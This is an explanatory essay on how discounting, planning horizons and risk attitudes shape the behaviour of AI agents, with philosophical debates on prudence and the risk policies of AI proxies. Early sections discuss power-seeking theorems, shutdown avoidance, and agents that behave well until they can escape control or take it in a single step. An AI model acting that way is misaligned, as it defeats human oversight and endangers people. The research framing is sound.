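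Bengio and colleagues extend the argument to all long-term planning agents, including those not produced by reinforcement learning. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to do so. They prefer a ban to a safety test because a capable agent may behave well until it has a real chance to escape control. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains that a test that gave the agent such a chance would itself be dangerous.

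A regulator would have trouble deciding which agents the ban covers, since neither an agent's γ nor its choices reliably show how far ahead it plans. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which are easier to observe. The ban would also rule out useful long-term planners. MONA partly addresses this objection, since an agent doesn't have to be trained to maximise distant rewards to carry out a long plan that its overseer understands.

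Alexander Turner and colleagues studied the link between planning and power mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power roughly as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Shutdown gives an agent little power because it leads to a single state that the agent can never leave. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, their theorems imply that choices which keep more possibilities open tend to be optimal for more reward functions, at any discount factor.

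A small example shows what γ changes. An agent can shut down and stay in one state forever, or carry on for d steps and then choose among three permanent states. Each state pays a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step the agent spends there. The best of three such rewards averages ¾, while a single one averages ½. The probability that carrying on is the better choice is therefore

(1 − γᵈ) · ½ + γᵈ · ¾ = ½ + γᵈ/4

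If the choice comes after one step, the probability is about 75% at a γ of 0.99. If it comes after 100 steps, the probability is 59% at 0.99 and 50.1% at 0.95. Discounting almost removes the advantage of distant options, but it never makes shutdown the more likely choice.

The more alarming conclusions apply to more patient agents. The result that agents generally tend to avoid shutdown applies to those that maximise average reward, the limiting case in which γ approaches 1. The claim that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1 is only a conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) conjectures that if some actions are optimal for more goals than others at one discount factor, the same is true at almost all discount factors. If so, lowering γ may weaken the tendency without removing it.

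These theorems rely on counting reward functions, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. The theorems also describe optimal policies, which training may not find. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves a further limit, that the options an agent might face cannot all be ranked by the usefulness of power for many goals. It still defends the basic idea, and argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bengio and colleagues are also most concerned about this situation.

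An agent with a reliably short horizon can still be dangerous. If it ignores distant rewards, it has no reason to spend years preparing to take control, but it may still take control if that requires only one step and brings an immediate reward. It may also gamble when its budget is low and its horizon is about to end, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues' assistant does.

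## Is short-sightedness a failure of prudence?

Taking a reward of 1 now over a reward of 10 later may be reasonable if the 10 is unlikely to arrive. But suppose someone is certain to live long enough to collect the 10, would enjoy it ten times as much, and takes the 1 only because it comes sooner. Many people would call this choice imprudent. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also irrational, and "prudence" has several meanings.

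### What prudence means

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what makes a whole life good. Latin writers translated his word for it, *phronesis*, as *prudentia*, the source of the English "prudence". People with practical wisdom want things worth wanting and can see what each situation requires. No condition on utility or discounting captures this, because a utility function represents only how strongly an agent favours each outcome, not whether the outcome is worth favouring. A miser who saves patiently all his life and never departs from his plan could satisfy every such condition and still lack practical wisdom.

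The modern ethical sense of "prudence" is narrower. According to Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, prudence requires people to promote their own overall good, and philosophers usually take this to include equal concern for all parts of one's life. If utility measures well-being, and the value of a life is the sum of the well-being in each period, then equal concern implies that the discount function should give every period a weight of 1, apart from any allowance for uncertainty.

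The assumption that a life's value is the sum of the value of its parts is open to question. Some philosophers think that a life that goes from bad to good is better than one with the same contents in reverse order. Brink does not defend this view, but accepts that a prudent person who held it could prefer to have the good things later. Such a person would care about the order of events because it affects the value of the whole life, whereas temporal neutrality only forbids giving weight to timing for its own sake.

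Economists use "prudence" for a property of the utility curve. An agent with Kimball's prudence, a positive third derivative, saves more when its future income becomes riskier. This condition does not involve the discount factor, γ. An agent with quadratic utility and a γ of 1 gives every period equal weight but does not save more when its income becomes riskier, so it is prudent only in the ethical sense. An agent with logarithmic utility and a γ of 0.5 does save more, but it is prudent only in the economic sense because it gives next year's well-being half the weight of this year's.

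Short-sightedness conflicts most directly with equal concern for one's whole life, so the main question is whether reason requires that concern.

### The case for equal concern

Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who sees a person's present and future from nearly the same distance, and so approves when the person gives up some ease now for greater ease later. Henry Sidgwick turned this idea into a principle: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." John Rawls agreed, in a passage quoted at length in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting* (Smartt, 2021), that nearness alone does not justify choosing a smaller good. He did allow people to give a near advantage more weight because it is more certain, and to consider how their capacity for enjoyment will change.

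Temporal neutrality permits much behavior that looks like impatience. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year can give next year's pleasures a weight of 0.9. Someone who expects to be too frail to travel at eighty can spend the travel money at sixty.

But neutrality also demands sacrifices, such as unpleasant visits to the dentist, and Brink asks what justifies them. The traditional answer is that the person who makes the sacrifice now is compensated by a larger benefit later. Critics of utilitarianism such as Robert Nozick point out that when a policy harms one person to help another more, the person harmed is not compensated. Compensation thus explains why people may be neutral between times in their own lives without having to be neutral between themselves and others.

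An obvious objection is that my present self isn't compensated for its sacrifice either, since only my future self benefits. Brink replies that it makes little sense to compensate parts of a person. A momentary self does not last long enough to act or to receive anything. Longer stretches of a life overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them, and nobody can say which one made the sacrifice and which one benefited. Many things people value, such as finishing a worthwhile project, also take a long time to achieve.

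Brink concedes that someone who worries about the separate parts of a life might want benefits distributed fairly among them, perhaps equally or with priority for the worst-off period. These alternatives also rule out caring less about a period because it is far away, so the objection does not support discounting. Still, compensation mainly shows that the sacrifice is fair to the person who makes it. Someone who cares little about the distant benefit can accept that and ask why refusing the sacrifice is irrational.

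### Proximus

In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines Proximus, who knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer. He often postpones a pain even though he knows this will make it worse, and he does not regret being this way.

The best objection to Proximus is that a pain will hurt just as much whenever it comes. Parfit argues that people who think it rational to pursue only their own interests cannot use this objection, because a pain also hurts just as much if someone else feels it. They consider who will suffer as well as how much, and Proximus asks why he may not also consider when. They need a further argument for why it matters who suffers but not when. Brink tries to supply one by appealing to compensation.

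Parfit also doubts that people think timing is irrelevant. A patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation later today, in either case without anaesthetic. Most people in his place would hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation, although that would mean more pain in their lives overall. Their inability to change the past does not seem to explain this preference, because people are also relieved when a pain they could not have avoided is over.

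This case is a serious problem for anyone who defends neutrality by saying that timing obviously cannot matter. It gives less support to Proximus, because people can care more about the future than the past and still weigh all parts of the future equally, and choices affect only the future.

### Do we become less connected to our future selves?

Parfit developed a different challenge in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). People are connected to their future selves by memories, by intentions they later carry out, and by lasting beliefs and character traits. Fewer of these connections hold over longer periods. If they are part of the reason for people's special concern about their own future, it can be rational for people to care less about their own distant future. The discount would depend on the loss of connections and only indirectly on time.

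Brink objects that this would weaken people's reasons to improve themselves. An addict who recovers may lose many old desires and habits, yet recovery is a standard example of what prudence recommends. Brink also argues that personal identity depends on continuity, a chain in which each stage has strong connections to the next. The chain can be unbroken even if its ends have little in common, and all its stages are equally parts of one life.

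Psychological connections also do not always weaken with time. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, gives the example of someone about to go through a temporary hormonal disruption that will change their personality. This person may have more in common with their self next month than with their self next week, and on Parfit's view should care more about next month.

Podgorski's most persuasive example concerns pain. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. Few people would advise him to choose the longer operation on the grounds that he will be barely connected to the man who suffers it. Lost connections may give people a reason to care less about their future selves' projects, which they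 may not share, but everyone's future self will want to avoid pain.

Dale Dorsey defends a bias towards the near by comparing it with partiality towards friends and family. Podgorski replies that the usual grounds for partiality do not apply. People owe their parents gratitude and have shared experiences with their friends, but they owe no more to the person they will be next week than to the person they will be in ten years, and they have shared no more experiences with one than with the other. Dorsey could still say that caring more about someone is itself a reason to favour them. But if "caring" means only giving extra weight to someone's interests, the same reasoning would justify favouring people with green eyes.

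### Can a trader exploit someone who discounts?

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that discounting on Parfit's grounds would make people accept trades that leave them worse off. Connections fade at different rates, and memories of everyday events disappear quickly while character traits last. Suppose Alice loses half of her remaining memory connections and a fifth of her remaining character traits each day, and gives the two kinds equal weight. Much of the early loss comes from memories, but later mostly traits remain, so the loss slows down. Today she values a unit of well-being two days away at 0.68 units one day away, but a unit three days away at 0.72 units two days away. Her discount is not exponential because it combines exponential discounts at different rates.

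To show the danger, Ahmed exaggerates the difference. On Monday, Alice values a unit of well-being on Thursday as much as 0.8 units on Wednesday. On Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she values it as much as 0.2 units on Wednesday. She starts with 60 units due on each day.

| Stage | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

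On Monday she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday, which she values at 24. On Tuesday she gives up 40 units on Thursday, which she now values at only 8, for 10 on Wednesday. She chose both trades freely, and together they leave her 10 units worse off on both Wednesday and Thursday.

This works only if a trader offers both exchanges in the right order and at prices between Alice's two rates. Callender points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that the trader has to know that she will change her mind, and at what prices. People seldom meet such traders, and the losses may be small. With rates of 0.72 and 0.68, a trader who persuaded Alice to move 60 units to Thursday and back could take only about 3 units from her.

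Alice's expectations also matter. Ahmed says that she will accept both trades even if she foresees them. That is right if Tuesday's offer will come whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses on Monday, she will still accept on Tuesday and end up with 70 and 20, which on Monday she considers worse than 50 and 50. But if Tuesday's offer depends on her accepting Monday's, an Alice who looks ahead will refuse the first trade and keep 60 and 60. She might also pay on Monday to make Tuesday's trade impossible.

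Alice must also discount the same way on both days. If she becomes more patient by Tuesday, she will refuse the second trade. Ahmed objects that it is hard to see why having lived longer should change how much she cares about a given delay. Podgorski answers that her growing patience needs no special reason and only has to be permissible. People's preferences change in many ways as they age. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday can also lose money by trading back and forth, and few would call that person irrational.

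Podgorski also reports an objection from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. If Alice stopped discounting, she would avoid these trades but make other choices that her present self considers worse, such as turning down 5 units of pleasure now to get 10 in a month. No alternative set of preferences does better by her present standards in every situation.

Ahmed's argument gives some cause for concern to people who discount for Parfit's reason, since doing so would sometimes lead them to frustrate their own aims. The argument does not show that short-sightedness itself is irrational. Someone who discounts exponentially at 50% a day is extremely short-sighted, but will never accept a pair of trades like Alice's.

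### Which discount function is rational?

Greene's *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* sets out the main positions with an example about cookies. Offered one cookie now or two tomorrow, you take one now, mainly because you get it sooner. Offered one in seven days or two in eight, you wait for two. Those who think the correct discount rate is zero object to the first choice. Economists who accept only exponential discounting object only to the combination of choices. People with a permissive view, such as Callender, don't object to either choice or to the combination.

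Callender first builds the best case he can for exponential discounting, arguing that two requirements together imply it. An agent's preference between two dated rewards should not change as the dates approach, since a trader could exploit the change. Its attitude to a delay should also not depend on the calendar date, since dates are arbitrary. Callender later published a similar derivation from premises that temporal neutrality suggests.

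Callender does not find the case convincing. He doubts that exploitable preferences are always irrational, and he thinks it is unreasonable to require people's preferences to stay the same while their tastes, information and circumstances change. A man who bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years earlier would seem odd. Janssens, Kramer and Swart questioned people in rural Nigeria on two dates and found that 43.4% changed their preference between an earlier and a later reward. But Callender reports that these changes were linked to a shortage of cash, and that some of the participants had unexpectedly lost income in between, which is a good reason to want money sooner.

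Callender also argues that time preference is impossible to isolate in practice. People age, their tastes change and they come closer to death, all of which give them reasons to discount. Where mortality is high and meals are uncertain, a steep hyperbolic discount may be the best policy. This argument is a useful corrective to treating impatience as a character defect. However, most of these reasons concern how likely or how large the later benefit is, so Sidgwick and Rawls would accept them.

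Greene replies that we can criticise time preference without isolating it. If you choose a fish and chip shop both because it is cheap and because it is more likely to give you food poisoning, the second reason is still a bad one. Similarly, nearness can be a bad reason for choosing one cookie now even if you also suspect that tomorrow's cookies will be stale. Smartt adds that a preference can rest on an arbitrary reason even if no experiment can reveal it. Miller, Norton and Latham, in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, consider preferences about the past, which some might regard as purer. If they are, people's pure preferences differ more than researchers had thought.

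Greene agrees with Callender that the exponential form has little to recommend it as a standard of rationality. If nearness is an arbitrary reason for preferring one time to another, the correct discount rate is zero. Rawls rejects all discounting for nearness, so citing him in favour of a constant positive rate is a mistake. A defender of the exponential form can answer that once people have allowed separately for danger, ageing and changing tastes, any remaining discount must be exponential if their plans are to be consistent. But this is only a reason for people who already discount to do so exponentially, not a reason to discount at all.

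For Greene, the remaining question is whether a preference can be irrational because of its content. Those who think only conflicts among preferences can be irrational should accept all kinds of discounting, and those who think content matters should accept none. Podgorski tests the same issue with Garfield, who minds a pain more on Mondays than on other days. Garfield's preferences never conflict over time, so no trader can exploit them. Calling them irrational requires rejecting the common view that people's reasons depend on what they want. Anyone willing to reject that view in Garfield's case has an equally good argument against Proximus.

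### Equal treatment over an endless future

A zero discount rate causes mathematical trouble if the future never ends, though not in a life of limited length. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking of endless futures can satisfy three conditions that each seem reasonable. Equal treatment requires that swapping the utilities of two periods makes no difference. Sensitivity requires that making one period better, and none worse, improves the whole. Continuity requires that if a series of futures approaches a limit, and each is at least as good as a given future, the limit is also at least as good as that future.

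The conditions conflict in the case of a future with one good day, worth 1, and nothing on any other day. Equal treatment implies that this future is just as good whether the good day comes tomorrow or in a million years. The longer the good day is postponed, the longer the future is identical to one with no good day at all. Continuity then implies that a future with no good day is at least as good as one with a good day tomorrow, but sensitivity implies that it is worse.

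Diamond's result does not depend on this notion of closeness, which arguably already neglects the distant future because it ignores differences that come late enough. The conflict remains even if two futures count as close only when their utilities are close in every period.

A defender of strict neutrality can give up continuity. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with the other two properties exist, but later work showed that nobody can define one explicitly, so they can't guide decisions. The defender can also leave some futures unranked against each other. Comparing running totals treats all periods equally and respects improvements, but it does not rank a future with payoffs 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on against one with payoffs 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, because the future with the higher total changes at every step.

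Even a complete ranking may not identify a best choice. In Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem, the reward rises from 1/2 towards 1 the longer the agent waits. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the best time to stop is step 31. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this kind of problem the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". This paradox is Greene's only reservation about a zero discount rate. To avoid it, Greene would allow a very slight preference for the near future, but only for those who live forever. Diamond's theorem does not justify mortal people in neglecting their old age.

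### Is caution part of prudence?

In ordinary speech, a prudent person plans ahead and also avoids unnecessary risks. Yet Brink says only that people should discount a future good by its improbability. Taken literally, this makes a 50% chance of some good worth half as much as the good itself, which is risk-neutral.

Expected utility theory allows people to be cautious about money if each extra dollar adds less to their well-being than the last. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory also allows them to be cautious about well-being itself. Buchak argues that people's goals do not determine how much a chance of doing very well should count against a guarantee of doing fairly well. Rational people can therefore weigh the two differently, just as they can have different goals.

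The argument for equal concern over time does not rule out risk aversion. Someone who gives up a pleasure this year for a greater one next year gets the greater one, but someone who gambles and loses never gets the prize, and the win that might have happened does not compensate anyone for the loss. Defenders of expected utility can reply that the loser did receive a chance of winning, but the dispute is about how much such a chance is worth.

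Their stronger objections concern a series of choices. A person with risk-weighted preferences may abandon a plan or refuse free information, which looks imprudent by anyone's standards. As with Alice's trades, whether this does any harm depends on which choices come up and whether the person can foresee them.

Defenders of expected utility also appeal to the long run, since gains and losses tend to even out over many gambles. Buchak's theory partly accommodates this. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². They value a single coin flip for $100 or nothing at only $25. Judged as a package, ten flips are worth about $412 to them, or $41 each, and a hundred are worth about $47 each. They would therefore refuse a single flip in favour of a sure $40, but choose ten flips over a sure $400.

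People who think about their whole lives will see most small gambles as part of a larger set of gambles and have little reason to be cautious about them. Choosing a career or having dangerous surgery is different, because a person may face such a choice only once and have no later gambles of similar size to make up for a bad result. Buchak's view that rational people may be risk-averse matters most for these choices.

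## Whose attitude to risk should an agent acting for others adopt?

A choice that one person makes once may be routine for software that acts for thousands of people. Few drivers ever have to decide in a split second whom to endanger, but copies of one driving program may face that decision every week. The company that writes the program is therefore in effect setting a policy for every car, whereas a driver can treat the decision as a one-off.

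The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk imposition by artificial agents*. A moral proxy makes decisions on behalf of people who remain responsible for those decisions. An artificial agent could be a proxy for its user, or for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once. Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whose proxy the agent is.

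### One rescue or a hundred

Designers usually write an objective that combines several goals, such as arriving quickly, saving fuel and avoiding accidents, then program or train the agent to maximise the objective's expected value. Such an agent can be cautious about money, but it is risk-neutral about the objective's value.

People are often not risk neutral. Suppose a rescue centre has one team and must choose between two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If all lives are equally valuable, an agent of the usual design takes the gamble, because it saves 1.5 lives on average. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even after reflection, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three were 34%, the gamble would still save more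 lives on average (1.02), but it is very hard to see why anyone would have to take it.

In another case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside while a car with two passengers comes up behind in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing both passengers. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

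If the agent stands in for an individual, it should be able to choose as that person would on reflection, which sometimes means choosing cautiously. But a designer might have to set one policy for 100 independent rescues. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). Over 100,000 lane decisions, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while always changing kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Caution looks unreasonable over this many choices, and Thoma concludes that a proxy for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each choice.

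A designer who appeals to the long run has to know how many times the gamble will be repeated. If the gamble were a 2% chance of saving 100 people, it would save two on average each time, but over 100 repetitions there would still be a 13% chance of saving nobody. It would take about 1,000 repetitions to bring the chance of doing worse than the safe policy down to 0.5%.

Thoma does not say whether the user's or the designer's perspective should take priority. People reasonably disagree about risk, and a company that imposes one attitude takes over decisions that individuals used to make. Users may also feel responsible for what their cars do, and would have to live with gambles they would have refused. But designers choose for all the cars at once, and to imitate cautious users they would have to accept about 100 extra deaths in every 100,000 lane decisions. The usual risk-neutral design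 already reflects the designer's perspective, though few designers acknowledge this.

Users sometimes have their own reasons to accept a common policy. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) notes that when self-driving cars affect one another, designers who take the aggregate view can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everybody. But in the rescue and lane cases the outcomes are independent, so a cautious user gains nothing from having everyone else's agent gamble too.

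A better reason to overrule the cautious user is that other people bear the risk. The car's passenger is safe in either lane. If none of the four people in the two accidents knows beforehand which accident they will be in, each has a 25% chance of survival when the team makes the certain rescue and a 37.5% chance when it gambles. Anyone who wants to survive prefers the higher chance, whatever their attitude to risk. This argument favours the gamble even if the choice arises only once. It is weaker when people know which accident they are more likely to be in, because someone who usually travels alone is more likely to be the person the policy abandons.

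### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions a coin flip that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, but said he would accept a hundred such flips. A hundred flips win $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money, which requires winning 33 or fewer, is 0.04%, the same as in the rescue case. But Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963).

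Suppose the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse a single flip no matter how much he had already won or lost. After 99 flips he would rather skip the hundredth, so he should prefer 99 flips to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The law of large numbers does not justify accepting the hundred flips, because it concerns the average result per flip, while the standard deviation of the total, a measure of its spread, grows from $150 for one flip to $1,500 for a hundred. Samuelson found the same mistake in the idea that an insurance company reduces its risk by insuring more ships.

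The proof depends on the colleague refusing a single flip at every level of wealth. A CARA agent that refuses one flip meets this condition, so it also refuses any series of flips, but other agents may not meet it. Ross (1999) argues in *Adding Risks* that expected utility theory does not forbid accepting a series of good bets. For example, suppose an agent counts each dollar below its starting wealth as 2.5 dollars. One flip is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to it, so it refuses. Two flips are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25, so it accepts the pair. After winning $200, it accepts another flip because a loss would still leave it above its starting wealth.

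Falling risk aversion is not enough to produce this pattern. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) examines agents that become less cautious as they grow richer. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts a single flip if it has more than $200, but needs about $248 to commit to two.

Thoma answers the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that the user faces one gamble and the designer faces a hundred, so nobody holds conflicting preferences. That is correct, but Samuelson's proof still applies to the designer. If a designer maximises expected utility and would refuse one more rescue gamble however many people the other copies had saved, that designer must refuse all hundred. The long-run argument therefore works only for designers whose caution about one rescue depends on how the others turn out.

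### When copies share the same error

The hundred rescues are safe taken together because they succeed or fail independently. But copies of one program may share training data, sensors and mistakes, so their rescues may succeed or fail together. The table shows how this changes the result of taking the gamble 100 times. The certain rescue would save 100 people in every row.

| Assumption about the 100 gambles | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
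|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 50% chance | 150 | 0.04% |
| 5% chance that a shared fault makes all of them fail | 150 | 5% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 150 | 50% |
| Independent, but the true chance is 30% | 90 | 78% |

In the second row, each gamble succeeds 52.6% of the time if there is no fault, which keeps its overall chance at 50%. The fault makes a bad result over 100 times as likely as in the first row, and adding more copies does not help. If every pair of gambles has a correlation of ρ, and each gamble has a variance of σ², the variance of the average result over n gambles is

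σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term approaches zero but ρ remains. With a correlation of 0.1, at least a tenth of the original variance is left however many copies there are.

In the last row, every copy believes the chance of success is 50% when it is really 30%. Repetition now makes a bad result more likely, because the gamble is worse on average than the certain rescue. The result of the certain rescue does not depend on the estimate, which is a reason for caution that the original case leaves out.

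The aggregate view therefore supports risk neutrality only for risks that the copies do not share. A designer whose whole fleet might have the same fault is taking one large gamble, and can be as cautious about it as a coordinator facing a single rescue. Using several independently built systems would reduce the shared risk, but only if their builders did not copy each other's data or methods.

Agents can also create shared risks by reacting to one another. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite sudden crashes in financial markets dominated by high-speed trading programs. They add that many risk-seeking agents could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk. Cautious drivers in Chicago already face this problem when traffic moves 20 miles per hour over the limit, because driving slowly is then dangerous.

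### Matching an agent to its user

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two kinds of agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude and users choose among several such tools, much as employees choose between conservative and aggressive pension funds. Copying the user's attitude is most appropriate when the agent represents the user, for example by sending emails in their name.

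The choice also depends on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet, and it pays off. If the client cares only about money, they have lost nothing. But if they also care about not being exposed to such risks, they have lost something despite the profit. In that case, an agent should defer to the client's attitude to risk, even when acting on a different one would earn more.

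A developer who wants an agent to copy a person's attitude to risk must first measure that attitude. In one standard method, from the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, a person makes ten choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger payment in each lottery rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery in the first four choices and the riskier one in the rest. In Holt and Laury's studies, between 56% and 81% of people were risk-averse.

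Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against training agents on answers to hypothetical choices like these. People are more cautious when real money is at stake, and which of two people appears more cautious depends on the method of measurement. Records of actual behaviour are better evidence, though they may not show which alternatives the person considered.

Their own proposal starts by asking users how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, answers to this kind of question predicted risk-taking in experiments with real payoffs. The developer would use the answer to put each user in one of five classes. A travel agent program might get someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle three hours before, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent would then adjust to the user's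 travel choices without applying what it learned to their health or investments. After a bad result, it could explain that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether to keep making such decisions.

The airport example shows the main weakness of this method. Someone who arrives an hour before a flight may hate airports rather than like risk, and Clatterbuck and colleagues want agents to keep that distinction. A score of 3 is also not enough to predict whether someone would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100. Whoever translates scores into actions has to decide that, so the result still depends on the developer's judgement. The general question also misses differences between areas of life. In the German survey, a single underlying trait explained only about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes across areas such as driving, health and finance.

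Adjusting an agent's attitude to risk for each area would help, but it would make the agent harder to test. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, point out that the more an agent's attitude varies with context, the less its behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere. They also found that only five of nine language models chose differently depending on who would benefit, so developers cannot assume that a model will adapt to its user unprompted.

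Privacy is another problem. A different paper titled *Position*, on health advice from language models, rejects tailoring caution to individuals because people would have to give AI companies details of their mental health, finances and criminal records.

### Limits and defaults

Some users want to take risks that no responsible developer should help with. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an investment agent that puts all its client's money into lottery tickets. They suggest that developers limit the attitudes to risk an agent can adopt, as a carmaker might limit how fast a self-driving car can go. Developers also need to limit what the agent does, because caution about one outcome can make it reckless about another. For example, a car serving someone extremely anxious about being late might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to have the best chance of arriving on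 time.

The limits are hard to set. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer no general standard, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting. Strict limits may be paternalistic when only the user stands to lose, but they are easier to defend when the agent endangers other people, who never agreed to the user's attitude to risk.

A developer who does not know a user's attitude to risk still has to choose a default. Lara Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, if the back seat belts in a car are broken, the driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but does not need permission to repair them and arrive late.

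Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts exposing someone to a loss as worse than depriving them of a gain, which is itself a risk-averse judgement. An adviser can also harm clients by being too careful. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a comparison of model portfolios in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%. These figures come from one country in a good period for shares. *Position* similarly calls overly cautious health answers unethical and dangerous.

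Buchak's rule also conflicts with the aggregate argument. If a developer applies a cautious default to a million users who face independent risks, the developer can be almost certain that the users will do worse in total than under a risk-neutral one. Each user might still prefer the cautious default, since a higher total does not compensate those who lose. The rule is most convincing for large, irreversible losses and least convincing for small choices that the same user will face many times.

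### What developers owe

Developers have a duty to take reasonable care not to harm the people who use their products. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, a developer breaches this duty negligently if it never finds out how risky its agent is, and recklessly if it knows but does too little about it. They therefore want developers to test agents with different attitudes to risk before release and publish the results. For agents that book travel, the results might include the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

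Published records would help users choose from a menu, but they are less useful for an agent fitted to one person, since nobody else has used the same agent. They also may not reveal the shared faults described above, because a fleet can have an excellent record until such a fault appears.

Developers should also be clear about who is responsible for what. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that the safety driver believed was working, yet prosecutors charged only the driver. Investigators thought the driver's distraction was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot meet its responsibility by giving people a supervisory role that they cannot realistically perform. The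 same applies if an agent asks its user to approve a risky plan at the last second, or offers a menu of risk settings without the user understanding the choices.

### Whose patience?

An agent acting for someone else also needs an attitude to delay, but the number of users matters less for delay than for risk. Good and bad luck average out across many gambles, whereas taking a smaller sum sooner loses each user the same amount however many users there are. If 1,000 users can each have $1 now or $1.10 later, taking the dollar now costs each of them ten cents, as it would a single user.

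The harder conflict is between a single user's own preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious about every short-term investment and also about having enough money at retirement. Choosing safely at every step will almost certainly leave the client with less at retirement, so an adviser who wants to defer to the client has to decide which preference to follow. An agent trained on the client's ratings of each investment would learn the short-term preference.

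Procrastination raises the same problem. The person in the earlier example who had to write a report by the fourth Saturday would ask an assistant on Friday to book Saturday morning for it, then ask on Saturday to move the booking. An assistant that always obeys the latest request will help the user procrastinate, but one that holds the user to Friday's plan will sometimes be wrong too, because people also change their plans for good reasons, such as an illness or a lost job. A designer could let users decide in advance which plans the agent should change only after a waiting period or when given a reason.

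## What attitudes to risk and time do language models show?

If someone asks an AI assistant to invest their savings without mentioning risk, the underlying language model's own attitude to risk affects the choice, even though nobody wrote that attitude into an objective. Researchers try to measure it by giving models the same kinds of choices that economists give people.

### Measuring an attitude from choices

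To measure attitudes to risk, Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, asking about each sure amount 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure tokens. It is about 10 for a risk-neutral model and lower for a risk-averse one.

In tests of patience, a model chooses between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. If it is indifferent between $70 today and $100 in 100 days, it gives that delay a weight of 0.7. Researchers fit a curve to many such choices, often the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + kt).

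Researchers can fit a curve even to inconsistent answers, so they also check for coherence. A model should not choose less money over more when nothing else differs, and its choice should not depend on which option comes first. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a stricter check by comparing a model's answers to ten established economic tests with the preferences implied by its play in strategic games.

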